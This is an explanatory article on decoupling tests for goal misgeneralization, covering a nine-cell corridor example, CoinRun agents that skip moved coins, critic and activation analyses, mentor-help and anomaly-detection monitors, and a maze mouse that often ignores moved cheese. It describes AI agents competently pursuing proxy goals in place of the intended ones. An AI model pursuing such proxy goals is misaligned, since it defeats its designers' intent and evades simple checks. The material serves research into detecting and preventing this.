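# Decoupling tests: telling whether a trained agent learned the intended goal or a proxy

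## Why training alone cannot show which goal an agent learned

A decoupling test is an experiment that separates two things that always or nearly always occurred together in an AI system's training, to show which one the trained system pursues. For example, if a coin lay at the right-hand end of every game level in training, a system that went for coins and a system that went for the right-hand end would have done equally well. The experimenter moves the coin, runs the system again and records where it goes. In the best-known case, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses to explain how AI systems can acquire unwanted goals, the agent ignored the moved coin and went to where the coin had always been.

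Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from reward. OpenAI's *Key Concepts in RL* describes a loop between an agent and its environment. At each step, the agent observes the environment and takes an action, the environment changes, and the agent receives a reward, a number that rates the current state. The return is the sum of these rewards over time. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, which sets how likely each action is in each situation. A level is one layout of the environment, with its own walls, starting point and coin. The training distribution consists of the levels used in training and how often each kind appears. Training adjusts the numbers inside a neural network until its policy earns a high average return on those levels.

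The same introduction states that the agent's goal is to maximize its return. That is a fair description of what training selects for, but only experiments can show whether the trained agent pursues the same goal in an unfamiliar level.

The designer has an intended goal, which the reward expresses during training. A proxy goal is a different goal that calls for nearly the same behaviour in training but different behaviour in some other situations. Suppose the two goals call for exactly the same actions on every training level. An agent that pursues the proxy then acts the same way as an agent that pursues the intended goal and gets the same score. Longer training on the same levels does not help, because no reward favours one goal over the other. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) stress in *Goal Misgeneralization* that an agent can end up with an unintended goal even when all the feedback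 it received was correct.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, use the term goal-environment ambiguity for this situation, in which two goals have the same set of best policies under every training distribution. They prove that if a training method may return any agent that is fully capable in such an environment, it may return one that pursues the wrong goal elsewhere. They do not estimate how likely this is. According to Shah and colleagues, which goal the agent learns depends on the inductive biases of the network and the training algorithm, meaning the kinds of solution they find most easily, and on chance, such as the random numbers the network starts from. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, expect these biases to favour proxies fairly often, since a proxy may rest on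 simpler features than the intended goal or provide rewards more often along the way.

An agent can also fail in a new level because it stops doing anything sensible, which is a capability failure. In goal misgeneralization, the agent keeps its skills but uses them to pursue an unintended goal. Shah and colleagues show both failures in one agent, which had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When they flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visits the spheres in a wrong order, the agent skilfully followed it around the obstacles and incurred repeated penalties. The score is poor in both cases, so an experimenter also has to look at the behaviour to tell them apart.

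### Levels that separate two goals

Some levels expose the difference between two goals and others hide it. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, gave this distinction an exact form, on which they then build theorems about training. Write θ for a level, π for a policy, R for the intended goal and R′ for the proxy goal, where a goal is simply a rule that assigns rewards. The value V(π, θ; R) is the return that policy π earns on average in level θ under the rewards of R:

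V(π, θ; R) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, E stands for the average over chance events, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, which makes a reward worth less the later it comes. Write Best(R, θ) for the set of policies with the highest value. A level is non-distinguishing if

Best(R′, θ) ⊆ Best(R, θ)

In words: every best policy for the proxy goal is also a best policy for the intended goal. Now pick a number C, zero or larger, and write Best_C(R, θ) for the set of policies whose value under R falls short of the maximum by at most C. A level is C-distinguishing if

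Best(R′, θ) ⊈ Best_C(R, θ)

In words: at least one best policy for the proxy goal misses the best possible score on the intended goal by more than C.

The definitions treat the two goals differently because Abdel Sadek and colleagues want to know whether training in a level would ever penalize an agent for pursuing the proxy. In a non-distinguishing level it never would, provided the agent pursues the proxy as well as possible. The other class is called "possibly proxy C-distinguishing" because a level belongs to it if even one of the best policies for the proxy loses more than C in reward on the intended goal, though the rest may do fine. With C set to zero, every level falls into exactly one of the two classes. With a larger C, some levels fall into neither, because pursuing the proxy there can lose some reward but never more than C.

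Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization as goal-directed behaviour that earns low reward in the new environment, but *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that they never define "low". The number C also provides a threshold, though only for the shortfall from the best possible score. The same paper argues that measures of this type do not distinguish underperformance from harm.

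### A corridor of nine cells

For example, an agent moves along a corridor of nine cells, numbered 1 to 9 from left to right, with a wall at each end. It steps left or right, and stays where it is if it steps into a wall. It collects a coin by entering the coin's cell, and the episode continues afterwards. In every training level, the agent starts in cell 1 and the coin is in cell 9. The intended goal gives a reward of 1 for collecting the coin. The proxy goal is "go right", which we can score as 1 for first reaching cell 9. The discount factor γ is 0.9.

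If the coin is d steps away, the highest possible return is γᵈ⁻¹, a formula that Abdel Sadek and colleagues use for their mazes. In training, γ is 0.9 and d is 8, so the maximum is 0.9⁷, or about 0.48. An agent that always steps right earns this maximum whether we count coins or arrivals at cell 9. The level is therefore non-distinguishing, and no number of training scores could show which goal the agent learned.

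Moving the coin away from the end of the corridor can leave the level non-distinguishing. Suppose the coin is at cell 4, five cells from the end, and the agent still starts at cell 1. An agent that always heads right enters cell 4 on its third step, as early as any agent could, so it scores the maximum of 0.81.

Someone who kept watching after the coin was gone might learn a little. An agent that shuffled about near cell 4 from then on would clearly not be making for the right-hand end. But one that carried on to cell 9 would fit both goals, since nothing in the coin goal settles what to do once the coin is collected. (For the same reason this level is not ambiguous in the sense of Friedl and colleagues, who require the two sets of best policies to be identical.)

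The level's classification changes if collecting the coin ends the episode. With the coin at cell 4, an agent that starts at cell 1 can then never reach cell 9, so every policy earns zero on the proxy goal and counts as a best one. That includes a policy that stays by the left wall and never touches the coin, so under the definition the level is now C-distinguishing for any C below 0.81. Yet an agent that has learned to head right still reaches the coin on its third step. Abdel Sadek and colleagues find the same problem in their mazes when the cheese blocks the way to the corner. An experimenter therefore has to work out what the suspected policy would do in a level and cannot rely on the classification alone.

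If the agent starts at cell 5 and the coin is at cell 2, the intended goal calls for three steps left, for a return of 0.81, while the proxy goal calls for four steps right. An agent that reaches cell 9 and stays there collects no coin, so the level is C-distinguishing for any C below 0.81. Of the proxy's best policies, even the one that earns the most on the intended goal touches cell 9 before turning back, so it gets the coin only on its eleventh step, for a return of about 0.35.

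This difference is visible in the score only because the discount factor γ is fairly low. With the γ of 0.999 that Abdel Sadek and colleagues used in training, the same detour would lower the return by less than 0.01 and would be much easier to spot in the agent's path than in its return.

So this level can distinguish an agent that seeks the coin from one that seeks the right-hand end, but it can't distinguish between the goals "go right", "go to the right-hand wall" and "go to cell 9", because all three send the agent to the same place. To separate the first two, one could let the agent pass through the wall and add cells beyond it. An agent that goes right would keep going, while one that goes to the wall would stop or come back. Langosco and colleagues did this in CoinRun, the video game in which they first moved the coin.

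The corridor may also teach an agent too little skill to test its goal. An agent that has only ever started at cell 1 with the coin at cell 9 has never needed to step left, and it may have learned only to press "right", whatever it observes. Langosco and colleagues list a diverse training environment as a precondition for goal misgeneralization because, without diversity, reinforcement learning tends to produce memorized sequences of actions that break when anything changes. Shah and colleagues also require that the agent be capable of the intended goal in the new situation. Their provisional criterion is that the agent should need only a little extra training to show this ability, compared with learning the task from scratch. A corridor agent that took as long as a fresh network to learn to fetch a coin on its left would fail this criterion, and its moving to cell 9 would then be weak evidence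 about its goal. The corridor is useful for checking definitions, but experiments need richer levels, which is why most of the game tests use a program to generate levels with new walls and obstacles each time.

### The logic of a test

The corridor contains the whole procedure in miniature.

1. List the rival goals, meaning those that would have earned a high score in training. The features they rest on are confounded: in training, they always or nearly always occurred together.
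2. Find a level in which the rivals predict different behaviour. Making the change that produces it is the decoupling intervention. Most often the experimenter changes the environment, but an intervention on the network's internal workings or on a language model's beliefs can serve the same purpose.
3. Check that the agent remains competent there.
4. Run the agent, many times if chance plays a part, and record which feature its behaviour follows, including the runs in which it follows none.

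The competence check matters because an agent with no goal can appear to prefer the coin. An agent that starts at cell 5 and steps left or right at random will reach a coin at cell 2 before the right-hand end in four runs out of seven, because the coin is nearer. An experimenter who only counted arrivals would report a mild preference for coins. The experimenter could detect the random walk from the length of its path, since it takes twelve steps on average to reach either the coin or the end, while a purposeful agent needs three to reach the coin or four to reach the end.

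Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, apply the same logic on a large scale. They trained agents to reach an object of a given colour and shape in mazes, using over 100 different training sequences, and then placed each agent in mazes with two objects. They note that the training objective does not constrain what an agent does when it meets a new pair. For each of 276 pairs, they ran 100 episodes and recorded which object the agent reached first, or that it reached neither within 200 steps. An agent that had merely broken down would fall into that last category.

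A test works by elimination. If the corridor agent walks purposefully to cell 9, it is very unlikely that it learned "get the coin", but every other goal that would lead it to cell 9 remains possible, including goals nobody has thought of. Testing on more levels can rule out more goals, but no level can distinguish a goal that gives a reward of 2 per coin from one that gives 1, because both call for the same behaviour everywhere. Langosco and colleagues borrow terms for this from Amin and Singh, who studied the related problem of inferring a reward function from observed behaviour. The uncertainty is representational if two goals differ only in such a rescaling, and this is harmless for most purposes. It is experimental if the goals would call for different behaviour in some situation the agent has not yet been in. Decoupling tests address experimental uncertainty.

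Before the experiments were run, Evan Hubinger's *Concrete experiments in inner alignment* (2019) proposed training an agent where several simple goals explain the reward equally well, testing it where those goals differ, and looking for a proxy that the agent pursues competently at the expense of the true reward. In September 2019 Hubinger followed this with a maze example, in which a green arrow marks the end of every training maze and the experimenter puts the arrow somewhere else for the test. Hubinger's intended goal was the end of the maze and the arrow was the proxy, whereas in the later experiments with cheese the object is the intended goal and the place is the proxy. The procedure is the same in both cases, and which outcome counts as a failure depends only on what the designer wanted.

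In the same month, Matthew Barnett proposed a maze of keys and chests. The agent earns reward only for opening chests, and each chest uses up a key. Keys are scarce in training, so an agent that just hoards them does well. The test makes keys plentiful and chests rare. Barnett also suggested comparing the trained agent with two hand-written ones, one that collects keys and one that opens chests, so that the experimenter doesn't have to judge its behaviour by impression alone. Langosco and colleagues later built versions of both mazes and added CoinRun.

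## Moving the coin in CoinRun

CoinRun is a platform game in which a character starts at the far left of a level and has to reach a single coin while avoiding lava, buzzsaws and moving enemies. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game to measure how well trained agents cope with levels they have never seen, so a program generates every level. In the 2018 version, the program first draws a difficulty from 1 to 3, which influences how many sections the level has, how long and high they are, and how often obstacles appear. The agent receives a 64 by 64 pixel colour image centred on its character, so it sees only the part of the level around it.

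Langosco and colleagues trained agents for 200 million time steps on 100,000 CoinRun levels where the coin always lay at the far right, next to a wall. Touching the coin gave a reward of 10 and ended the episode, and nothing else gave any reward. An agent would therefore behave the same way in these levels whether its goal was to get the coin, go right or go to the wall. The team then ran the agents in new levels where the coin lay in a random reachable place.

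The agents still got past the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and continued to the right-hand end. This result was consistent across ten training runs, each started from a different random seed. In an earlier version of the work, *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) observed that the agent sometimes runs into the coin by accident, which later complicated the scoring.

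Langosco and colleagues counted capability failures and goal misgeneralization separately. A capability failure is a run in which the agent dies or gets stuck, so that it reaches neither the coin nor the end of the level. The researchers measured these in the training environment, where the coin is usually at the end. A run counts as goal misgeneralization if the agent misses a randomly placed coin and reaches the end. An agent has to survive the whole level to add to this second count, so clumsiness can't inflate it. The team's conference slides also include a capability failure in the same game, which the researchers produced by changing the contrast of the images the agent received.

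Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different learning algorithm and ten seeds, and got the same result. In their videos, the agent dodges monsters and obstacles, goes to the end without the coin, stays in the level until time runs out and gets a reward of zero. Their network also had a memory, which makes it less plausible that the agent wanted the coin but kept losing track of it. That could have explained the behavior of Langosco and colleagues' agents, which had no memory and chose each action from a single image, so a coin that had scrolled off the screen could no longer affect what they did.

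jbkjr and Langosco (2021), in *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, also tested a CoinRun agent that other researchers had trained and published. *Understanding RL Vision* (2020) had examined the inner workings of this agent, which failed only about one ordinary level in 200. In levels with moved coins, it too ignored the coin unless it ran into it. But Jacob Hilton pointed out in a comment that the agent had been trained on the original version of the game, while the moved-coin levels came from a later version without the two grey squares that display the character's speed. The test therefore changed the speed display as well as the coin's position. This probably mattered little here, since the agent still ran competently to the end, but a decoupling intervention is easier to interpret if it changes only one thing.

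### Coins collected by accident

An agent heading to the right-hand end will touch some coins because they are in its path. Shah and colleagues, for example, chose a horizontal position for each coin and dropped the coin until it landed on something solid, which can easily put it where the character runs. To interpret a success rate, an experimenter needs a coin-blind baseline, the rate at which a policy that ignores the coin collects it by accident.

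Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained a standard agent in CoinRun, using the same amount of training as Langosco and colleagues, and ran it in 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. It got the coin in 59.13% of them. A baseline policy that switched at random between moving right, jumping right, and pressing right and down together got the coin in 55.50% of levels.

Is the difference real? For a success rate p in n independent levels, the standard error, which measures how far chance typically moves the result, is

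√(p(1 − p)/n)

With p = 0.5913 and n = 50,000, this is 0.22 percentage points. Armstrong and colleagues don't state how many levels they used for the baseline. If they used 50,000 again, the standard error of the difference is 0.31 points, and the gap of 3.63 points is almost twelve times as large. Even if they used only 1,000, the gap would still exceed two standard errors. So the luck of the draw in levels is a poor explanation. (The calculation applies to this one trained agent. Another training seed might have produced a larger or smaller gap, and the number of test levels has no bearing on that.)

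A real gap need not come from coin-seeking, however. A policy that ignores the coin has to survive as far as the coin and then happen to touch it:

P(gets the coin) = P(reaches the coin's position) × P(touches the coin once there)

Suppose both policies touch the same share of the coins they pass. Since 59.13 / 55.50 is about 1.065, the trained agent then only has to get as far as the coin 6.5% more often than the random one. If the random policy gets there in 80% of levels, for example, the trained agent needs to get there in about 85%. It could easily do that after 200 million steps of practice at staying alive, since the random policy jumps without regard to what is in front of it. Armstrong and colleagues also think it plausible that the whole lead comes from avoiding monsters, lava and getting stuck.

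They also trained an agent that does seek coins, as an upper reference point for the scale. Their proprietary algorithm, ACE, collects images from 50 levels with moved coins, without any reward information. It then generates two hypotheses about what the training reward was for, and a person picks the right one by comparing two images. After 100,000 further steps of training on the chosen hypothesis, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels. The standard agent's score was less than a quarter of the way from the random policy's score to this one. This comparison is rough, because the coin-seeking agent may also differ in how well it survives, and nothing suggests that 71.70% is the best possible score.

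*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* criticizes the lack of a threshold for "low" reward, and these figures are an example of why a threshold matters in practice. The standard agent collects the coin in most levels. Its reward is low compared with its reward in training but slightly higher than that of a policy that ignores the coin.

Langosco and colleagues had computed their baseline differently. They worked out how often a policy that treated the coin as invisible would still catch it, then compared how often this policy and the trained agent reached the end without the coin. The trained agent did so less often, so it slightly beat this baseline as well. The two sets of figures aren't comparable. Armstrong and colleagues report that a member of the earlier team confirmed the difference in baselines and found the newer scoring reasonable.

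Shah and colleagues made the cleanest comparison by running the same agent with the coin visible and with it invisible, and the agent earned nearly identical rewards. Making the coin invisible doesn't change the agent's skill, so any difference in reward would have to come from seeing the coin. The random right-mover of Armstrong and colleagues is a less clean baseline because it differs from the trained agent in how well it avoids lava, as well as in whether it could be seeking coins. The average rewards in the two runs could still match if the coin attracted the agent in some levels and repelled it in others, which a level-by-level comparison would reveal. But training seems unlikely to produce such an even balance, so there was probably little, if any, coin-seeking in these agents.

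The agent's behaviour at the end of the level supports the same conclusion. In one level that Armstrong and colleagues describe, the standard agent ran past the coin to the right-hand wall and kept jumping against it. It had plenty of time to go back, since an episode lasts up to 1,000 steps and an agent can reach the wall within a few dozen. It also did not need to remember where the coin was, because the coin was still on the screen. In the same situation, the coin-seeking agent turned round and fetched it. This is a single level, which the researchers picked because the contrast was clear. A count of how often each agent turns back when it can see the coin from the wall would be stronger evidence than the overall success rate.

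Agents sometimes miss the coin for other reasons. In another of their levels, the standard agent stayed on the left and never went near the monsters, so it reached neither the coin nor the end. The success rate alone doesn't distinguish these failures from those where the agent runs past the coin. To tell the two apart in their mazes, Abdel Sadek and colleagues also scored each agent on the proxy goal, which they never used in training. An agent that pursues the proxy does badly only on the intended goal, unlike one that has lost its skills, which does badly on both.

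*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) uses CoinRun to illustrate a definition of intention. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would have acted differently had the outcome been guaranteed anyway. Someone walking to a shop to buy milk, for example, will turn back if they learn there is milk at home. By this definition, the standard CoinRun agent did not intend to get the coin, because it keeps moving to the end of the level even when the coin is placed directly in front of it. The idea is good, but CoinRun isn't well suited to it. Touching the coin ends the episode, so no one can see whether an agent that seeks the coin would then behave differently from one that merely runs into it. To apply the definition properly, an experimenter would have to give the agent the coin and let the level continue.

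### A wall the agent can pass through

As in the corridor, moving the coin does not distinguish "go right" from "go to the wall", so Langosco and colleagues made the end wall passable. The agent reached the wall in 114 runs, and each time it passed through and kept moving right.

The agent never stopped at the wall in 114 runs, so one can be 95% confident that it stops there in less than about 2.6% of runs. "Go right" therefore describes the agent better than "go to the wall".

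Later accounts of the experiment tend to be less precise. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), for example, describes the learned goal as "go to the end of the level". This is accurate for levels with a solid wall, but it fits levels with a passable wall only if "the end" means the furthest point the agent can reach rather than the place where the coin used to be.

In training, however, the episode ended as soon as the agent touched the coin beside the wall, so no agent had to learn to stop there or ever saw what lies beyond. An agent that had in some sense learned to head for the wall might therefore run through it out of habit and then see images unlike any it had seen before. This makes it less surprising that the agent ran on, though an agent seeking the wall should still have turned back at least occasionally. The test shows that the agent's behaviour does not depend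 on stopping at the wall. It provides weaker evidence that the agent aims to move right rather than doing so by default.

### What the critic valued

Langosco and colleagues' agents have two parts, a policy and a critic, which share the layers that process the image. The critic estimates how much reward is still to come, and the training algorithm uses these estimates to judge whether an action turned out better or worse than expected. The critic does not choose actions, so the policy can act in ways that the critic rates as poor.

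To find out what the critic had learned, Langosco and colleagues gave it 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, some with a coin in view and some without. Its estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere. A visible coin made no significant difference to them at any stage.

So the critic had also learned to rely on something other than the coin, but its proxy differed from the policy's. In a typical run with the passable wall, the critic's value estimate peaked at around step 35, when the agent was just to the left of the wall. If the policy had pursued high value estimates, the agent would have stayed there or returned, but it kept running right. Langosco and colleagues conclude that the critic had learned "move to the wall" as a proxy for the coin, while the policy had learned "move right" as a proxy for the wall. They warn that such a mismatch could cause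 trouble even where the critic has learned the correct values, because the policy may still have learned a proxy for them.

The critic learned an unreliable cue for reward, whether or not one calls this a goal. It only forecasts reward, but accurate forecasting for an agent that ignores coins would not produce its estimates. Such an agent still touches more than half of the coins, going by the baseline of Armstrong and colleagues, so a coin ahead should raise the forecast considerably. A bare wall with no coin beside it should lower the forecast to nearly zero, because the agent will just stand there and jump. The critic's estimates were wrong in both cases.

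The network may still have responded to coins. The same team computed attribution maps, which mark the pixels that most affect the critic's output. The end wall stood out at least as much as the coin, but the researchers could not rule out that the coin had some influence. *Understanding RL Vision* gives stronger evidence for a coin detector. It describes a feature in the third of the network's five convolutional layers that responds to coins. (A feature is a pattern of activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes an input.) At one point, a curved yellow-brown shape in the background appeared next to a wall, and the critic's estimate jumped from 95% to 98% for a single step. The researchers concluded that the network had mistaken the shape for a coin.

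When jbkjr and Langosco applied the same tools to levels with moved coins, the critic generally no longer gave the coin positive weight. Coins appeared in several features, together with buzzsaws or coloured ground, and no feature detected coins regardless of their surroundings. jbkjr and Langosco call the results somewhat inconclusive. Hilton suggested that a coin feature might still have been present but too weak to be selected, because they had used the moved-coin levels to choose which features to examine. Hilton proposed selecting features in ordinary levels and then measuring their effect in the modified ones.

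The network may have learned to detect a coin in its usual place, beside the wall. This would fit the false alarm, in which the yellow-brown shape also stood next to a wall, and would explain why the coin feature seemed to disappear when the coin moved. But this is a guess, and the studies used different agents and partly different versions of the game.

### Does the agent know that the coin is there?

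In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested whether an agent could avoid pursuing the wrong goal by asking for help in unfamiliar situations. They trained one agent in ordinary CoinRun levels and a second agent, the mentor, in levels with randomly placed coins. Then they ran the first agent in 1,000 levels with moved coins. Whenever it asked for help, the mentor chose the action for that step.

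At first, the agent asked for help when it was uncertain, as measured by how its policy spread probability over the possible actions. This improved the results somewhat, but most of the requests came at the right-hand wall, after the agent had already passed the coin. It rarely asked for help at the coin itself, even though the coin's position was the only deliberate change from training. This may be because an agent that moves right regardless of where the coin is has no reason to be uncertain when it reaches one, whereas standing at the wall in a level that has not ended is a new situation for it.

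The team then tried an anomaly detector, a program that learns what normal data look like and flags whatever deviates. One version used the images, and another used the activations in the second-to-last layer of the agent's policy. Neither clearly did better than asking for help at random moments. For the version that used activations, Trinh and colleagues found no correlation between the requests for help and the appearance of a coin in the middle of the level.

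To find out how much better a strategy could be, they trained two helpers directly in the levels with moved coins. At each step, a helper decides whether the agent or the mentor acts. One helper saw the game's images and the other saw only the agent's activations. Both did far better than all the earlier strategies, but they worked differently:

| Helper | Asked for help with coin present | Asked for help with coin absent |
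|---|---|---|
| Reads the image | 11.4% of the time | 0% of the time |
| Reads the agent's activations | 6.1% of the time | 13.4% of the time |

The helper that saw the images called the mentor when a coin appeared. The other helper tended to call the mentor near ledges, whether or not there was a coin. Many of the coins lay on ledges, so this was a good strategy for a helper that could not tell where the coin was. Training had given this helper a strong incentive to use information about the coin, but it used none, so Trinh and colleagues infer that the agent's activations do not represent the coin.

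This is suggestive but indirect, because a helper might fail to use information that is in the activations but hard to extract. A more direct test would be to train a simple classifier on each layer's activations to predict whether there is a coin on the screen. The layer matters because a network could detect coins early on and discard that information by the second-to-last layer, just before it chooses an action. So the finding does not contradict *Understanding RL Vision*, which located its coin feature in a middle layer.

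*Understanding RL Vision* also warns against equating a feature with an ability. When the researchers edited the network to suppress its buzzsaw-detecting feature, the share of levels the agent failed because of buzzsaws rose from 0.37% to 12.76%. When they instead left the network unedited and made the buzzsaws invisible, the share was 32.20%. The edited network was therefore still detecting many of the buzzsaws by other means. Likewise, failing to find the coin in one feature or layer does not prove that the network no longer detects it.

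If Trinh and colleagues are right, though, one could argue that the agent simply cannot see the right goal, rather than having a wrong one, and that moving the coin therefore tests its perception. Langosco and colleagues would still count this as goal misgeneralization, because their definition concerns the agent's behaviour in the new levels, whatever its cause inside the network. In their introduction, they mention that an agent might not recognize the coin in a new position and might therefore competently navigate to the wrong place. In their slides, changing the contrast left the agent unable to play properly, whereas moving the coin did not.

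Shah and colleagues' provisional criterion, that a capable agent should need only a little extra training to show its ability, supports the same conclusion. Armstrong and colleagues' coin-seeking agent needed 100,000 steps of further training in the new levels, 0.05% of the standard agent's 200 million. If a standard agent can learn to fetch moved coins that quickly, it was already close to being able to. The comparison is imperfect because ACE also used images from the new levels and a person's choice between two hypotheses. The extra training may also have worked by teaching the policy to detect the coin. In that case, the criterion would count poor perception as a lack of capability only if it took a long time to fix.

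In this case, saying that the agent lacks a coin goal may be much the same as saying that it lacks information about coins, since both would have the same cause. Going right already earned the full reward in training, so passing the coin's position to the part of the network that chooses actions would not have increased the reward. Training with some coins placed elsewhere removes this cause, and it does produce agents that seek coins.

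The distinction matters more to someone who wants to monitor the agent. If the agent's activations represent a misplaced coin that the policy ignores, an alarm based on those activations could go off immediately. If they don't, the alarm can only go off once the agent reaches the wall, after the mistake, so the monitor also needs to look at the images.

### What each test excludes

The hypotheses so far all assume that the agent is pursuing a destination or a direction. It could also be following a fixed reflex, such as "press right, and jump if something is in the way". It can't be replaying a memorized list of button presses, because that would fail in levels it has never seen. But an agent with the reflex would get through new levels, run past the coin, continue through a passable wall and jump forever against a solid one. Langosco and colleagues have a formal measure of whether behaviour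 is goal-directed, but they computed it only for a simple grid world.

An experimenter could distinguish the reflex from a goal of getting as far right as possible by building a level where the only route to the right starts by going left. An agent with the goal should take the detour, while one with only the reflex would get stuck. The agent would first have to learn to turn back on other levels, since otherwise it might fail only from lack of practice.

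In the table, "excluded" means the result would be very unlikely if the hypothesis were true, and "open" means the test does not rule out the hypothesis. The row on the critic covers only the critic's estimates, not how the policy chooses actions.

| Test and result | Get the coin | Go right | Go to the wall | Fixed reflex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New levels, coin at the right-hand end: the agent gets the coin | Open | Open | Open | Excluded only if it is a memorized sequence |
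| Coin moved: the agent usually runs past it to the end | Excluded as the main goal | Open | Open | Open |
| Comparison with a random right-mover: 59.13% against 55.50% | A weak tendency remains open | Open | Open | Open if it includes dodging |
| Coin made invisible: nearly identical reward | Excluded, except for a very weak tendency | Open | Open | Open |
| Coin in view behind an agent at the wall: it does not turn back | Excluded in that level | Open | Open | Open |
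| Wall made passable: the agent runs through in 114 of 114 cases | Not tested | Open | Excluded | Open |
| Critic's estimates: no effect of the coin, highest value just before the wall | Excluded for the critic | Excluded for the critic | Open for the critic | Not tested |
| Helper that reads the agent's activations: no sign that it uses the coin | Less likely | Open | Open | Open |

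## Moving the cheese in a maze and editing its location inside the network

In CoinRun, a coin can scroll out of the agent's view, but Langosco and colleagues ran a second test in which the agent sees the whole level at every step. The agent is a mouse that starts in the bottom-left corner of a maze and gets a reward of 10 for reaching a piece of cheese, which ends the episode. In the original game the cheese can be anywhere, but the team adapted an idea of Hubinger's and always put it in the top-right corner during training. When they then placed the cheese at random, the mouse ignored it and went to the top-right corner.

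As in the corridor of nine cells, "get the cheese" and "go to the corner" had called for the same actions in every training level. The maze is better than CoinRun at ruling out a simple reflex, though. An agent that just pressed "up" or "right" whenever it could would get stuck in dead ends, while this one found its way through mazes it had never seen. (The mazes of Abdel Sadek and colleagues are a rebuilt version of this environment, with a fixed size and a simpler layout of randomly placed blocks.)

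### A mouse that sometimes goes to the cheese

Langosco and colleagues trained 15 of these networks, numbered 1 to 15. For network n, the cheese lay on a random free square among the n × n squares in the top-right corner. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examined network 5, which has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers.

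The choice of network matters because, in most of its training mazes, a mouse that walked to the corner square and stayed there would miss the cheese. So the agent must have learned something about cheese, and the open question is how far that carries over when the cheese lies elsewhere. *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* (Turner, Mini and colleagues, 2023), the blog post that preceded the paper, showed that the same mouse walks to the cheese in some mazes and past it in others.

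To study the choice, the team needed mazes where the mouse had to pick between the cheese and the corner. These mazes have no loops, so there is exactly one shortest route between any two squares. The routes from the start to the cheese and to the corner begin the same way and usually split at some square, called the decision square. If the cheese lies on the way to the corner, there is no decision square, and a mouse heading for the corner will reach the cheese by accident.

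Mini and colleagues ran the agent once in each of 10,000 random mazes. They discarded mazes without a decision square and those with the cheese in the 5 × 5 training region, which left 5,239. A mouse that took the direct route to the corner would collect the cheese in none of these, which serves as a baseline, like the coin-blind baseline in CoinRun. The actual mouse collected the cheese in 71.4% of them.

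The team then tried to predict, from the layout of a maze, whether the mouse would reach the cheese. They used logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of features into a probability p:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + b₃x₃

Here x₁ is the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right square, x₂ is the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese, and x₃ is the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese. The weights b₁, b₂ and b₃ were all negative, so the mouse is less likely to get the cheese when any of these distances is larger. On mazes not used in the fitting, the predictions were right 82.4% of the time. Always predicting "reaches cheese" would be right 71.4% of the time, so using the three distances eliminates a little over a third of that baseline's errors.

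If the mouse had chosen at random, with the same odds in every maze, no feature of the maze would have helped predict its choice. Mini and colleagues conclude that the agent pursues several goals and that the context determines which one prevails. There are at least three other explanations.

One possible explanation is clumsiness. The policy picks its actions with some randomness, so a longer walk to the cheese gives it more chances to take a wrong turn, and x₂ would then predict failure even if the cheese were always the mouse's goal. To check this, the team edited mazes by hand to lengthen the walk from the decision square to the cheese while keeping the straight-line distances the same, and looked only at the first move from the decision square. The mouse became much less likely to turn towards the cheese, which clumsiness later in the walk can't explain. The edit is itself a small decoupling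 intervention, because it separates x₂ from x₃, which are strongly correlated in random mazes (0.89).

Another possibility is that the mouse assigns fixed values to the cheese and the corner, and discounts each by how many steps away it is. That would explain x₂, but not the straight-line distances, which don't affect how long a walk takes. Turner and colleagues describe a maze where the mouse detours four squares for cheese near the corner, and another where it won't detour two squares for cheese farther away. Fixed values don't readily produce this pattern.

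Of the three distances, the cheese's distance from the corner matters most. Removing it lowers accuracy to 75.9%, while removing either of the others lowers accuracy by less than one percentage point. When Mini and colleagues repeated the regression for networks 3 to 15, the weights on x₁ and x₂ were negative in all 13 cases. The weight on x₃ was negative in nine, zero in three and positive in one. The claim that the mouse responds to the straight-line distance to the cheese, regardless of the length of the walk, therefore has the weakest support of the findings.

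The third alternative is that the mouse has a single, more complicated goal. The team suggested one example, in which the mouse gets a little value at every step for being near the corner and some more for sharing a square with the cheese, and doesn't know that the cheese ends the episode. They doubted that this would fit the data in detail, but not every goal of this kind can be ruled out from choices at decision squares. "Several goals that depend on context" is therefore best read as a compact description of the behaviour, which doesn't by itself show that the network has a separate part for each goal.

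"The agent wants the corner" is a worse description. It is wrong for most mazes with a decision square and for some of the others, because the mouse often stops short of the corner and occasionally ends up somewhere else. Turner and colleagues admit that they had expected a cheese goal and a corner goal, and at first dismissed behavior that didn't fit as exceptions. The description does suit the networks with less varied training. Networks 1 and 2 did not pursue cheese outside the top-right 5 × 5 squares.

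### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

Behaviour can't show whether the mouse passes the cheese because it doesn't detect it or because something else influences it more, so the team looked inside the network. A convolutional layer slides small filters across an image. Each filter produces a channel, a grid of activations whose positions roughly match positions in the image. About halfway through this network, there are 128 channels of 16 × 16 activations, or 32,768 numbers.

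The researchers moved the cheese around in a maze and found that the pattern in 11 of the 128 channels moved with it. Channel 55, for instance, has positive values where the cheese is and mostly negative ones elsewhere. These channels follow the cheese even when it is far outside the region where it lay in training, so the cheese's location is probably available halfway through the network even when the mouse walks past the cheese. In CoinRun, by contrast, Trinh and colleagues found no sign that the agent's late activations represent a misplaced coin.

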